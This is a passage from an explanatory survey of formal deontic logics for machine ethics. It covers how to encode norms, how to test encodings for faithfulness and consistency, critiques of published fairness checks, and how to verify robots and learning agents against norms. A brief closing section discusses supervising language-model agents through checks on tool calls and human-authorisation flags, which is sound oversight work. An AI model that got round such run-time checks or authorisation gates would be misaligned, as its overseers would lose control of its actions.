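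With plain first-order predicates, Obliged(you, meet) and Obliged(you, rescue) can both be true even if the theory also rules out doing both, because no axiom connects obligation with ability. The theory stays consistent, but the program produces two instructions and no reason to prefer one. If the designer adds axioms that whatever prevents an obligatory act is forbidden, and that no act is both obligatory and forbidden, the theory becomes inconsistent.

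Conflicts of this kind don't arise in Horty's value-based logic, where at least one action is always optimal. That is only because the designer has already decided how a kept promise compares in value with a life.

### Letting one rule defeat another

Default logic, defeasible deontic logic and answer set programming all drop monotonicity, so a new fact can overturn an earlier verdict. The surgeon's case shows how each of them works. Suppose that cutting would harm Jan, that the operation would save her life and that she consents. The norms are:

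- Rule 1: if cutting would harm the patient, don't cut.
- Rule 2: if the operation would save the patient's life and she consents, cut.
- Priority: rule 2 outranks rule 1.

In Horty's default logic, the program looks for a *stable* set of rules, which contains every rule that should count and no others. A rule counts if its condition holds, its conclusion doesn't contradict what the set already supports, and no stronger rule whose condition holds supports the opposite. The reasoning goes as follows:

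1. The conditions of both rules hold.
2. A set with only rule 1 is unstable, because rule 2 is stronger and supports the opposite.
3. A set with both rules is unstable, because their conclusions contradict each other.
4. An empty set is unstable, because it leaves out rule 2.
5. A set with only rule 2 is stable, so the surgeon ought to cut.

If Jan doesn't consent, only the condition of rule 1 holds, and the surgeon ought not to cut.

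Without the priority, there are two stable sets, one for each rule. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* describes two ways to derive duties in such cases. A designer can accept a duty if at least one stable set supports it, so the surgeon ought to cut and also ought not to. This doesn't make everything obligatory, because no single set supports both conclusions. Or the designer can accept only duties that every stable set supports, which leaves the surgeon with neither duty.

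Defeasible deontic logic has a more direct procedure. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) defines a theory as a set of facts, a set of rules and a "superiority relation" that ranks pairs of rules. To derive a duty to cut, the program takes three steps:

1. It finds a rule in favour of cutting whose condition holds, which is rule 2.
2. It finds every rule against cutting whose condition holds, which is only rule 1.
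3. It checks that a stronger rule in favour of cutting defeats each rule against it. Rule 2 outranks rule 1, so the duty follows.

Without the priority, the third step fails for cutting and for not cutting, so the program derives neither duty.

Rule 2 may be too strong, since it obliges the surgeon to operate when perhaps she is only permitted to. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) shows how to write an exception to a prohibition as an explicit permission instead. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) notes that such logics can also represent exceptions to exceptions. For example, a third rule could defeat rule 2 if Jan was too confused to consent. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses defeasible deontic logic to write laws for robots, including backup duties that take effect when a robot violates its original duties.

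Answer set programming has rules of the form "A if B, unless there is a proof of C". Dyoub and colleagues consider such languages suitable for ethics because ethical rules generally tolerate exceptions. Following Wright's method, a designer could first write the surgeon's rules without a priority:

- Rule 1: don't cut if cutting would harm the patient, unless there is a proof of "cut".
- Rule 2: cut if the operation would save her life and she consents, unless there is a proof of "don't cut".

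A solver then tests possible sets of conclusions. To test "cut", it deletes rule 1, because that rule's exception applies. It also removes the "unless" clause from rule 2, because "don't cut" isn't among the conclusions under test. The remaining program yields exactly "cut", so this is an *answer set*, a set of conclusions that the program supports. "Don't cut" passes the same test, so the program has two answer sets and someone has to choose between them.

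To give rule 2 priority, the designer replaces the "unless" clause in rule 1 with a named exception that holds whenever the operation would save the patient's life and she consents. Only "cut" then remains, and the output lists the exception that led to this result.

Such exceptions are easy to get wrong. In Wright's example of the minor who killed someone, a natural first attempt is to write two rules, "punish killers unless they are minors" and "don't punish minors unless they are killers". Both rules make an exception for this defendant, so the program reaches no verdict.

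### Who ranks the rules?

A priority is partly an axiom and partly structure. The designer adds "Rule 2 outranks rule 1" to the theory like any other norm, and the logic determines what a higher rank does. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* places no restrictions on the ranking, so a designer could mistakenly rank each rule above the other, and the three steps above would then yield both verdicts. In answer set programming, the designer writes the priority into the rules themselves, so the logic supplies only the treatment of missing proofs. *Reasons as Defaults* (Horty 2007) also lets the program derive priorities by default reasoning, so a hospital could write rules about which rules take precedence.

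Some systems build in a ranking, usually that a more specific rule defeats a more general one. This wouldn't help the surgeon, because neither rule is more specific; a case can meet the condition of either one without meeting the other. Wright argues that such a ranking would also be wrong for law. Suppose courts should punish killers, all soldiers are killers, and courts should not punish soldiers. The rule about soldiers is more specific, so it would automatically protect a soldier whose killings were war crimes.

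Wright wants courts and legislatures to rank the rules, and the program to show them the options, so the ranking may differ from place to place. In one example, a self-driving car can't brake in time for five people crossing a highway illegally, and can avoid them only by swerving into a motorcyclist. Where manufacturers must pay for deaths regardless of fault, Wright expects them to program the car to swerve, since one death costs less than five. Where the pedestrians' fault rules out compensation, the car will stay on course. Wright considers both legal rules legitimate. Many people would be uneasy about letting liability determine whom a car kills, but the logic can't supply the ranking, so someone has to.

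A court also can't rule in time for a patient who is bleeding on the operating table. Wright mentions fallback rules for conflicts that nobody has resolved, but doesn't supply them. An alternative is to learn priorities from past decisions. Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx, an advice system for medical dilemmas that learned from examples when one action takes precedence over another. The quality of its advice on a new dilemma depends on whether the examples were sound and similar enough to that dilemma.

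Another option is to rewrite the rules until they no longer conflict. Rule 1 would become "don't cut if cutting would harm the patient, unless the operation would save her life and she consents". Rewriting makes each rule easier to check on its own, but the rules get longer with every exception. Wright thinks that logics for revising a set of rules, which Alchourrón helped to develop, may be the most promising way to make law consistent, because a defeasible theory can keep rules that appear to conflict and store their ranking separately. Wright reports that Alchourrón himself objected that defeasible deontic logics obscure the difference between describing the law and prescribing it.

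### Testing reasons instead of listing exceptions

John Hooker thinks that well-stated principles don't need a logic of exceptions. In *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, a position paper in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024), he points out that the generalization test assesses an act together with the agent's reasons for it. A surgeon who cuts because it will save a consenting patient has a different plan from a robber who cuts because the victim won't hand over a wallet, so the test can permit one and forbid the other without a general ban on harm that would need an exception. He adds that defeasible logic describes a process of reasoning, whereas the test only has to give the outcome.

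This works for the surgeon if her plan includes all her reasons. But suppose a nursing robot plans to give a certain painkiller whenever a patient is in pain, and a new patient is allergic to it. The plan is wrong for this patient unless it has an exception for allergies. The designer still has to foresee that exception, but now writes it into the robot's plan instead of the moral principle. If the plan does require that the patient has no allergy, and her chart has no information about allergies, the robot needs a default assumption.

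Conflicts are harder for Hooker's approach. A plan to keep lunch appointments and a plan to rescue drowning people could both pass the test, since everyone could adopt either. He suggests a designer can also check the test propositions for consistency. But each proposition only states that something is possible, so two can be true even when you can't both keep your appointment and save Max. The designer would have to think of the combined situation first and then test a plan for it. Hooker's tests also run offline, while the robot follows the rules in its rule base. He may be right that moral principles don't need defeasible logic, but a robot that acts on incomplete information probably does.

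### What counts as harm?

All these methods need someone to describe the new case in the system's vocabulary. The surgeon's case began with the statement that cutting harms Jan. If the designer had recorded the operation only as "repairs a heart valve", the ban on harm would not have applied and the case would have needed no exception. Similarly, if Jan agreed to have her appendix removed and the surgeon finds a tumour, someone must decide whether her consent covers removing the tumour. That is a moral and legal question, and the prover will accept either answer as a premise.

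Adding rules to settle whether a term applies can only raise the same question about the terms in the new rules. The logic in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* has "constitutive" rules, which specify what counts as what, alongside the rules that create duties. A hospital could use a constitutive rule to state that a signature counts as consent if the patient was competent and well informed, but staff would then have to judge whether the patient was competent.

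Wright's program for killings in self-defence has the same limitation. It classifies a shooting as self-defence if the defendant used force, was under attack and retreated. In the example, the killing also meets the definition of murder, but Wright adds self-defence as an exception to the rule against murder, so the program classifies the killing as permissible. If we delete the fact that the defendant retreated, the exception no longer applies. Lawyers could argue about whether two steps backwards count as a retreat, but the program needs the answer as an input.

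## How can the encoding itself be checked?

A proof that a robot complied with its norms is worth no more than the formulas in it, so the designer has to check the encoding too. This involves four questions:

- *Faithfulness*: does the software's version of the logic have the same valid formulas as the logic the designer chose?
- *Consistency*: can the norms and the facts all be true together?
- *Redundancy*: does any norm already follow from the others?
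- *Intended conclusions*: do the formulas imply what their authors meant, and nothing the authors would reject?

Programs can do much of the checking for consistency and redundancy. Faithfulness requires a mathematical proof, and only someone who understands the norms can say what they should imply.

### Is it the right logic?

An embedding of a deontic logic in higher-order logic is faithful if a formula is valid in the deontic logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. If an invalid formula had a valid translation, the prover could establish duties that the deontic logic doesn't support. It would miss duties that the logic does support if a valid formula had an invalid translation.

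Benzmüller and colleagues report a proof of faithfulness for system E, whose Isabelle file has only about 30 lines. The proof matches models of E with models of higher-order logic so that the same formulas are true in both. Higher-order logic also has non-standard models, in which "every function" covers only some of the functions, so a countermodel of that kind might not refute the formula as people normally understand it. This hasn't caused trouble in practice, because the model finders return only finite models, which are always standard.

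A faithfulness proof covers the definitions on paper. The program could still have bugs, so Benzmüller and colleagues also recommend benchmark tests. Nor does the proof show that the logic itself gives the right answers. Benzmüller and colleagues proved their encoding of a version of Carmo and Jones's logic faithful, but that version gives you an actual duty to burn the letter once the post office has closed.

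### The LogiKEy method

LogiKEy, the framework that separates the logic from the domain theory and the application, organises these checks by layer.

At the logic layer, the designer chooses a logic and a semantics for it, then embeds it. The designer uses a model finder to confirm that the embedding is consistent, and provers to derive the logic's original axioms and rules from the embedded semantics. The designer then proves that the embedding is faithful, tries the logic on known puzzles such as Chisholm's, and runs benchmarks. If a result is unexpected, the designer returns to an earlier step.

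At the domain layer, the designer writes the norms and definitions and then queries them. Provers can show that a duty follows or that an action complies, while model finders can show that the norms are consistent or that a duty doesn't follow. If the norms conflict, the designer also wants to find the smallest conflicting set.

At the application layer, the designer builds the logic and the norms into a component that governs a real system, such as a smart home.

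The work can start at any layer. The formalisation of Gewirth's argument for universal rights, for example, started with the moral theory, which determined what the logic had to express. According to Benzmüller and colleagues, the provers helped find and fix some minor faults in the argument.

### Peter's data

The data protection example, in which KD implied an obligation to kill Mary, shows how the layers work together. The domain theory contains a piece of data that belongs to Peter, who is European, so EU law protects it. Someone has processed it unlawfully. In KD, the three norms are:

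1. protected → O(lawful)
2. protected ∧ ¬lawful → O(erase)
3. O(protected ∧ lawful → ¬erase)

The prover that derived a contradiction from this theory also listed the premises it used: the facts, all three norms and axiom D. The list shows the designer that the conflict depends on the logic as well as the norms.

To try another logic, the designer changes the line at the top of the file that imports KD so that it imports E instead. The vocabulary, the facts and the test questions can stay the same, because in both logics a formula is a function from worlds to truth values. Benzmüller and colleagues did rewrite the norms, however, using E's conditional operator:

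1. O(lawful|protected)
2. O(erase|protected ∧ ¬lawful)
3. O(¬erase|protected ∧ lawful)

Nitpick finds a model of this version, though it found none for the KD version. It also finds a countermodel to the claim that someone ought to kill Mary.

The KD norms had to be rewritten for E. They would run in it unchanged, because E also has an unconditional O, and they would pass the consistency test. But they require Peter's data to be both erased and kept in every best world, so no best world can exist and everything becomes obligatory, including killing Mary. LogiKEy makes it easy to swap the logic and keep most of the file, but the designer has to check that each norm still means the same thing under the new operators.

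Even the rewritten norms yield an unconditional duty to keep the data, much as R2 had an unconditional duty in E to record a dose it hadn't given. Benzmüller and colleagues queried the E version about consistency and about Mary, but not about the duty to keep the data. A compliance program would have to query what is obligatory *given* the unlawful processing, which is to erase the data.

Both versions also imply that Peter ought to be European, because they assume that he is European at every world. This is harmless here, but it shows why the test questions should include conclusions that the encoding should not imply.

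### Norms that add nothing

A norm is redundant if the other norms already imply it. A designer can test for this with the method that Furbach and colleagues applied using Hyper.

Suppose the designer had written norm 2 in KD as O(protected ∧ ¬lawful → erase). The contradiction would disappear, but norm 1 would already imply the new version for Peter's data, as happened with one translation of Jones's duty not to tell. A redundant norm isn't always a mistake, since laws often repeat themselves, but here the test shows that the formula no longer specifies what the company must do after a violation.

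Frame conditions can be redundant too. E has exactly the same theorems whether or not every two worlds must be comparable, so a designer who added this requirement hoping to settle hard choices, such as one between two careers, could prove nothing new with it. Benzmüller and colleagues remark that this redundancy has gone largely unnoticed in the literature.

### What the EU AI Act would require

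Real legislation needs more than conditional duties. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, read the Act several times to find out what a logic would have to express, and then tried out some of the candidate logics in LogiKEy:

| Feature of the text | Example | Suggested logic | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties, bans and permissions | "shall", "shall not", "may" | KD | Yes |
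| Duties that follow a violation | Correcting a system that breaks the rules | Carmo and Jones | Yes |
| Duties of particular agents | A provider's quality management | STIT | Yes, with difficulties |
| Beliefs | Having "reason to consider" that a system breaks the rules | Logics of knowledge and belief | No |
| Time | Checks before a system goes on the market | Temporal logic | No |
| Exceptions | Some police uses of biometric identification | Non-monotonic logic | No |
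| Matters of degree | "strictly necessary" | Fuzzy logic | No |

A single sentence often combines several of these features. Under Article 20, for instance, providers of high-risk AI systems who believe, or have reason to believe, that a system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. That sentence involves a particular agent, a belief, a time limit and a response to a violation.

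In the simpler experiments, Isabelle derived the expected verdicts from encodings of the Act's banned practices and of some duties that arise after a violation. When Lawniczak left out one of the facts that a ban required, Nitpick correctly found a countermodel.

Encodings of particular agents' duties were harder to check. Isabelle proved most of the axioms of a STIT logic with time and refuted none, but Nitpick couldn't find a model. Lawniczak suspects that the logic has only infinite models, which Nitpick can't search for. Two attempts to add agents to Carmo and Jones's logic did slightly better. One had models with up to two worlds, and the other, more flexible version had models with only one world.

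A one-world model is weak evidence that a theory of duties works. In Carmo and Jones's original logic, a statement can be an actual duty only if it is true in at least one alternative that is still open and false in at least one other. No statement can be both true and false in a single world, so nobody in a one-world model has any actual duties.

The encoding of Article 20 also passed its consistency test, but it omits the provider's belief. Under the formula, a provider must inform the authorities whenever a high-risk system doesn't comply. A provider with no reason to suspect a fault could therefore violate the formula without violating the article. This was a known simplification, because the experiments didn't yet cover beliefs, but no model finder could have detected the omission.

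To fit Chisholm's pattern, Lawniczak also added a norm that a provider whose system complies must *not* take corrective action, but acknowledges that "need not" may be a better reading. "Must not" is written O¬c and "need not" is written ¬Oc, where c stands for taking corrective action, and a consistent theory can contain either.

### Eight tests for a Kantian axiom

Singh turned the question of intended conclusions into a set of tests for her version of Kant's principle. Each test is a statement that philosophers' accounts of Kant, or common moral intuitions, suggest the system should satisfy:

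1. The principle adds something to the underlying logic.
2. If something is a duty for one person, it is a duty for everyone.
3. Duties never contradict each other.
4. A duty to do A and B is equivalent to a duty to do A together with a duty to do B.
5. Acts that not everyone could perform are forbidden.
6. The principle assesses maxims, not just acts.
7. The system can forbid acts that depend on a convention, such as false promises.
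8. The system can forbid acts that don't, such as killing.

Singh's control was Carmo and Jones's logic without any Kantian axiom, and it passed none of the tests. Kroy's version passed only the first two.

For test 1, she used Nitpick to check whether her principle already held in the underlying logic. Nitpick found a countermodel with one person and one world, so adding the principle as an axiom strengthens the logic. After she added it, Nitpick found a model with two people and one world, which shows that the axiom is consistent with the logic.

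Two weaknesses in the tests make the perfect score of Singh's own version less impressive. The tests aren't independent, since Singh proves that a system that passes test 4 also passes test 3. More importantly, tests 5, 7 and 8 all check that the system forbids something, and no test checks that it permits anything, so a system that forbade every maxim would pass those three.

### A definition that forbids too much

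Singh's definitions, as printed, come close to doing that. Her axiom applies only to well-formed maxims, which satisfy ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A(s)) at every world, where C stands for the circumstances, A for the act, G for the goal and s for the agent. A conditional is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false, so the definition has drastic consequences:

1. At every world, C is true, while A(s) and G are false (the maxim is well-formed for s)
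2. s does not will the maxim (line 1, since willing it means doing A wherever C is true)
3. Not everyone wills the maxim (line 2)
4. If everyone wills the maxim, it is ineffective for s (line 3, since the "if" part is false)
5. The maxim is not universalizable for s (line 4 and the definition)
6. The maxim is prohibited for s (line 5 and the axiom)

The derivation works for any act and goal, so even the maxim of giving a painkiller to relieve pain is prohibited if it is well-formed. But few realistic maxims are well-formed, because their circumstances would have to hold at every world. "When I am short of money" fails this condition if the model has any world where I am not short of money, and the axiom then implies nothing about the maxim.

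The Isabelle output in Singh's paper fits this reading. In Nitpick's countermodel to the principle, the maxim's circumstances are true, and its act and goal are false. The proof that lying is prohibited uses neither the assumption about trust nor the definition of a lie, so the same proof would also show that telling the truth is prohibited.

The proofs of permission have a different problem. Singh assumes that the joker's maxim is well-formed, so by the derivation above the axiom prohibits it. But Isabelle also proved that the maxim is permissible. If "permissible" excludes "prohibited", as it normally does, her assumptions contradict the axiom, so every verdict on the joke can be proved.

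The lie to the murderer leads to the same contradiction, since Singh assumes that your maxim is well-formed too. The proof that your lie is permissible uses only the assumptions that the *murderer's* maxim is well-formed and that the murderer is at the door at every world. Neither is about your lie or its purpose. When a proof's premises seem to have so little to do with its conclusion, they may well be inconsistent.

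Nitpick's model didn't reveal this because it only had to satisfy the axiom and the logic, not the assumptions about jokes or murderers. Singh could have caught the problem by asking for a model that also satisfied each example's assumptions, just as a hospital has to test its norms together with the facts of the ward. Another useful test is to ask for a well-formed maxim that its agent wills, but none exists under the printed definitions.

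She probably meant that the circumstances shouldn't *guarantee* the act or the goal, which only requires each conditional to be false at some world. That change isn't enough if willing a maxim still means acting on it at every world where the circumstances hold. There would be a world where C is true and s doesn't do A, so s still wouldn't will the maxim, and lines 2 to 6 would follow as before. To avoid this, willing would have to concern one world at a time.

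### Which mistakes are easier to find?

A mistake in a norm is easier to find when the norm is an axiom. The prover can list the axiom among the premises it used to reach a bad verdict, and the designer can delete it and see what changes. If the norm is instead part of the acceptability relation, as in Kalala and colleagues' rule about locking doors, or part of the values in a model like Horty's, a strange verdict may be the only sign of the mistake.

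Mistakes in the general links between moral words are easier to find in a built-in encoding, at least if the logic is well known. Logicians have spent decades testing KD and its rivals on puzzles, and a faithful embedding lets a designer rely on their results. With first-order predicates, the designer has to check that each link holds, for example by using a model finder to look for an act that is obligatory but not permitted.

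Conflicts between norms are easiest to find in KD, because axiom D turns them into contradictions. A conflict can go unnoticed in a first-order encoding whose predicates aren't linked. It can also go unnoticed in E or in Carmo and Jones's logic, since both have models in which opposite duties hold. A designer who leaves KD because it can't handle violations therefore can no longer rely on contradictions to reveal conflicts, and should check directly whether the theory makes any act both obligatory and forbidden.

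Neither encoding helps much in catching a formula that is consistent and adds something new but describes the wrong situation. Someone has to read Article 20 alongside its formula to notice that the provider's belief is missing.

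## How can a system be checked against the encoded norms?

A correct encoding doesn't guarantee that a machine follows the norms in it. A hospital with norms for its nursing robot, R2, can look for breaches in records of what R2 did, in a model of everything R2 might do, or in the action R2 is about to take. It can also build a norm into R2's training:

| Method | What goes in | What a positive result means |
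|---|---|---|
| Checking records | Norms and data about past decisions | The recorded decisions complied |
| Model checking | Norms and a finite model of the system | Every possible run of the model complies |
| Learning under a constraint | A norm, a reward and a model of the environment | The learned behaviour complies in that model |
| Checking at run time | Norms and a description of the current situation | The next action complies, if the description is correct |

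### Fairness in court and loan records

*Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025) checks records of past decisions. Its logic combines KD with operators for a single timeline. □A means A is true now and always will be, and ◇A means A is true now or at some later time.

Their general account of fairness includes three axioms about a system x:

- Ethical(x) → □Fair(x)
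- ¬Fair(x) → Biased(x)
- Biased(x) → ¬Ethical(x)

The last two axioms imply that an unfair system is unethical. A further axiom, that a system is ethical if an external tool explains its decisions, is harder to accept. Together with the first axiom, it implies that loan software with such a tool is always fair.

Priya and Rao then examine two systems: COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and a program that predicts loan approvals. They use public datasets and Z3, a solver that looks for a way to make a set of formulas true together. For each defendant, let a be "the defendant is African-American", p "the defendant has prior offences", h "COMPAS gives a risk score of 5 or more out of 10" and k "the data mark the defendant as a recidivist". For each loan applicant, let w be "the applicant is a woman" and l "the system approves the loan". Every formula applies to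 everyone in the data:

| System | Requirement | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | May assess people with prior offences | □P(p → k) | Satisfied |
| COMPAS | Must assess people without using sensitive attributes | O(¬a → k) | Not satisfied |
| COMPAS | Must not label people recidivists because of sensitive attributes | ¬P(a → h) | Not satisfied |
| COMPAS | Must not label people without prior offences recidivists | ¬P(¬p → h) | Not satisfied |
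| COMPAS | Must let people it labels recidivists appeal | □(h → ◇P(appeal)) | Satisfied |
| Loans | Must decide every application | □(applied → O(l ∨ ¬l)) | Satisfied |
| Loans | Must approve anyone with good enough credit or income | □(credit ∨ income → l) | Satisfied |
| Loans | Must treat applicants with similar finances alike | O(similar → (l₁ ↔ l₂)) | Not satisfied |
| Loans | Must not base decisions on gender | ¬P(w → l) | Not satisfied |
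| Loans | Must let rejected applicants appeal | □(¬l → ◇P(appeal)) | Satisfied |

The failures look like evidence of discrimination, but the formulas don't express it. Take the ban on labelling people because of sensitive attributes:

1. ¬P(a → h) (the requirement)
2. O¬(a → h) (line 1 and the definition of P)
3. O(a ∧ ¬h) (line 2, since ¬(a → h) is equivalent to a ∧ ¬h)

Line 3 requires every defendant to be African-American and to have a low score. A single white defendant in the data violates it, however fairly COMPAS treats everyone. By the same reasoning, the loan requirement about gender is met only if every applicant is a woman whom the system rejects.

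The second COMPAS requirement has a different flaw. Priya and Rao use k to mean that the system assessed someone, but take its values from a column that records reoffending. The formula therefore requires everyone who isn't African-American to have reoffended. Their example of a failure is a person recorded as a recidivist despite a risk score of 1, which suggests a wrong prediction rather than the use of race.

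Some of the passes mean just as little. "Approve or don't approve" is a tautology, and KD makes every tautology obligatory, so a bank that ignored all its applications would also pass. For appeals, the algorithm includes a stipulation that the loan system lets people appeal exactly when it has rejected them, so every lender meets the appeals requirement, including one that never hears an appeal.

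The algorithm also declares permission and obligation as functions but gives Z3 no rules for them, so Z3 can assign them any meaning that makes the formulas true. It could treat everything as obligatory, for example, and the second COMPAS requirement would then pass regardless of the data. The algorithm as published therefore can't produce the reported failure.

Records describe only what happened, while OA ("A is obligatory") is about acceptable worlds, so no amount of data can settle whether A is obligatory. A program should instead derive duties from the norms and the facts of each case, then look for records where A was obligatory but didn't happen.

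A check for discrimination also has to compare decisions. A suitable norm might be that if two defendants differ only in race, COMPAS gives both of them a high score or neither. The loan requirement about similar finances compares pairs, which makes it the most informative of the ten. But it doesn't mention gender, so different outcomes for two men with similar finances would violate it too. A lender with a strict cut-off at a credit score of 650 could also violate it by approving someone with 651 and rejecting someone with 649.

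A more direct test would change only the defendant's race and run the system again, but this requires access to the system. Priya and Rao use recorded decisions instead, and present their results as an illustration of the method, not as findings about the deployed systems.

### Is the norm an assumption or a question?

*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues, 2026) uses Z3 to check rules for software that looks for signs of mental illness in people's financial data. One rule forbids collecting or using data without valid consent, and another ends a participant's consent once they withdraw. Z3 showed that the rules are consistent, but in the model it found, nobody collects or uses any data.

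Adedeji and colleagues acknowledge that this model is vacuous, so they also tested specific violations, such as collecting data without consent. Z3 found each violation impossible. It did find a model in which the software collects data and complies with all the rules.

The violations are impossible only because the encoding treats the rules as facts. "The software collects data without consent" contradicts "Nobody collects data without consent", even if real software does collect data without consent. Such tests can reveal a badly written rule, but they provide no evidence that a particular system complies. Adedeji and colleagues call for further tests with real data.

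To test a system, the designer should include a description of the system, S, in the premises and leave out the norm, N. The solver should then look for a model of S ∧ ¬N. If there is none, everything that S allows the system to do complies with N. If there is one, it is an example of how the system can break N.

### Every run of an agent program

In model checking, S is a finite model of the system and its surroundings. A program explores every state the model can reach and either confirms that a property holds on every run or returns a run that violates it.

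Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster (2016) worked on autonomous systems that rank their available plans by ethical principles. According to *Formal Raising*, verification can establish that such a system always selects the most ethical plan available under a given policy. Benzmüller and colleagues mention an unmanned civilian aircraft as a typical application, where the aim is to check that its decisions comply with the Rules of the Air.

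For R2, the property could be that whenever it selects a plan, no available plan ranks higher. Suppose a programming error makes R2 reuse its previous plan when its battery is low. Tests on a fully charged robot would miss the error. If the model includes the battery, a model checker will reach the low-battery state and return a run in which R2 picks the wrong plan.

The guarantee covers only the choice between available plans. If R2's only plans are to withhold a painkiller or to give a dangerous dose, it passes the check by choosing whichever ranks higher. The model checker also takes the ranking as an input, so it can't detect a bad ranking.

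Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, build models from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions, then query them in a temporal logic. One query might be whether any run contains a forbidden action. *Formal Raising* reports that their 2026 work adds changing environments, several agents and a case study of an unmanned aircraft.

### Which duties does a self-driving car have?

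A designer who uses Horty's value-based logic doesn't write the duties down, so the first task is to find out what they are. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas developed a model-checking algorithm for this. Its input is an automaton, a finite set of states with transitions between them. Each transition has a weight, and a function combines the weights along a run into the run's value. For a car, this value could be the shortest time to collision during the run.

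To check whether the car ought to see to it that A, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. For each action available now, build a version of the automaton in which every run starts with that action.
2. Find the highest and lowest values of the runs in each version.
3. Discard an action if another action's lowest value is above its highest value.
4. Check whether A is true in every run of every remaining action. If so, the obligation holds.

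Suppose the possible runs are worth between 7 and 10 if R2 gives a painkiller now, and between 0 and 6 if it waits. The algorithm discards waiting, so R2 ought to see to it that the patient gets the drug.

Ties cause a small error. Suppose giving the drug is worth between 5 and 10 and waiting is worth between 0 and 5. Giving it dominates waiting under Horty's definition, because no run of giving is worse than any run of waiting and some are better. But the algorithm doesn't rule out waiting, since 5 isn't above 5, and so it fails to detect the obligation to give the drug.

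The result also depends on who counts as an agent. In the earlier example with a nurse who may look in, giving the painkiller is worth 10 or 5 and waiting is worth 6 or 0. If the nurse is an agent, the model compares the two actions with her choice held fixed. Giving the drug is then better whether or not she looks in, so R2 ought to give it. If the model treats her visits as chance, it compares the full ranges of values, which overlap, so R2 has no obligation to give the drug.

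The running time grows in proportion to the size of the automaton but exponentially with the length of the formula for A. For conditional obligations, it also grows exponentially with the number of steps needed to settle whether the condition holds. With five possible transitions from each state and ten steps, there are up to 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) paths to consider.

A positive result means that the car has the obligation, not that it fulfils it. If its controller doesn't choose optimal actions, a car with a duty not to cut in can still cut in.

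Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented the algorithm and applied it to a highway driving controller from the literature. They compared its obligations with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules proposed by Intel's Mobileye division. One rule is that right of way "is given, not taken". Let p be "the car proceeds" and g "every other car gives it right of way". The natural formalisation has a strange consequence when the car is sliding on a wet road and can't stop:

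1. The car ought to see to it that ¬p ∨ g (the rule)
2. p is true in every possible future (the car can't stop)
3. The car ought to see to it that g (lines 1 and 2)

The car therefore has a duty to make everyone else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider this unreasonable and rewrite the rule to say that, at all times, if the car doesn't have right of way, it doesn't proceed. But "if not g, then not p" is equivalent to ¬p ∨ g, so the same argument applies to the new rule. They also offer a rule for rear-end collisions that forbids only deliberately causing one, and the car automatically complies when it can't avoid a collision. A similar rule might work better for right of way.

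Formalising the driving rules also exposed a problem with them. The rules make a self-driving car responsible only for potential accidents between itself and other cars. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that, as they interpret the rules, the car is allowed to help cause a crash between two other cars, for example by cutting across two lanes so suddenly that another driver swerves.

### Learning to act within a norm

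If an agent has learned its behaviour from rewards, someone who finds a breach then has to change that behaviour. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) provides one algorithm that checks whether an agent has the right obligations and another that modifies its policy, which specifies the action to take in each state, to meet them. The paper illustrates both algorithms on simple grid worlds and on finite models that approximate neural policies.

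*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* includes the norm in the search for a good policy. The designer supplies the probabilities of each action's results, a reward that represents the agent's mission, and a formula for the norm. In one example, a home care robot earns rewards for finishing its morning tasks quickly, but breakfast should usually follow the shower, and medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days. A reward that captured all these expectations would be hard to design.

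Ordinary policy improvement repeatedly changes some of a policy's actions to increase its expected reward. The new method takes the norm into account at each improvement step. The paper proves that the search reaches a local optimum among the policies that satisfy the norm, and illustrates it on sample models. A better policy may still exist. For example, a search that tries one change at a time would miss a more efficient morning schedule that requires two changes if either change alone would break the norm.

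The norms in this method can include probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.99, medication follows breakfast". Someone has to justify the number, because even a small daily failure rate makes a failure fairly likely over a month. If the requirement applies separately to each day, and the robot fails on 1% of days at random, it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30 days.

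This approach combines the two encodings. The logic can calculate obligations from values, but the designer writes the constraint as an explicit formula and keeps it separate from the reward.

### Checking the next action

The normative supervisor, a framework that Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2021, examines one situation at a time. It translates the current state and the applicable norms into defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover derives what the agent ought to do. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses these conclusions during training to decide when to punish the agent. The agent learns to balance avoiding violations against its other goal, and the paper reports that this works regardless of the size of the punishment.

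Punishing an agent during training doesn't prevent it from breaking a norm later. A supervisor could also check each action at run time and block any that violates a norm, much like the separate ethical reasoner that Benzmüller and colleagues propose. This doesn't require a model of every possible future, but the theorem prover has to be fast enough to check each action before the agent takes it.

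Checking one action at a time can also leave the robot unable to meet a later obligation. Suppose R2 has one dose left at 11:30. Giving it to H2 is permitted, so the check allows it, but at noon H3 is due a dose and R2 has none. A model checker could find the problem in advance if the model includes the stock of drugs and H3's needs.

Whether a supervisor can detect a breach also depends on deadlines. It can detect a breach of "report the error within an hour" once the hour is over, but never a breach of "report the error eventually", because the report might still come. Priya and Rao's requirements about appeals contain no deadline, so a supervisor can never detect a breach of them either.

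Agents that run on language models are harder to supervise, because they can produce any text. *Formal Raising* says that verifying the internals of such models is unrealistic with current techniques, and recommends writing specifications for parts of the system that a program can inspect, such as tool calls and memory operations. For example, a rule could allow a dangerous action only after a person has authorised it. A program can enforce that rule if only valid human approval can set the "authorised" flag. Adedeji and colleagues suggest that a language model with the rules in its instructions could oversee another system. It might handle ambiguous cases better, but its verdict wouldn't prove that the system follows the rules.

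### Formal checks throughout development

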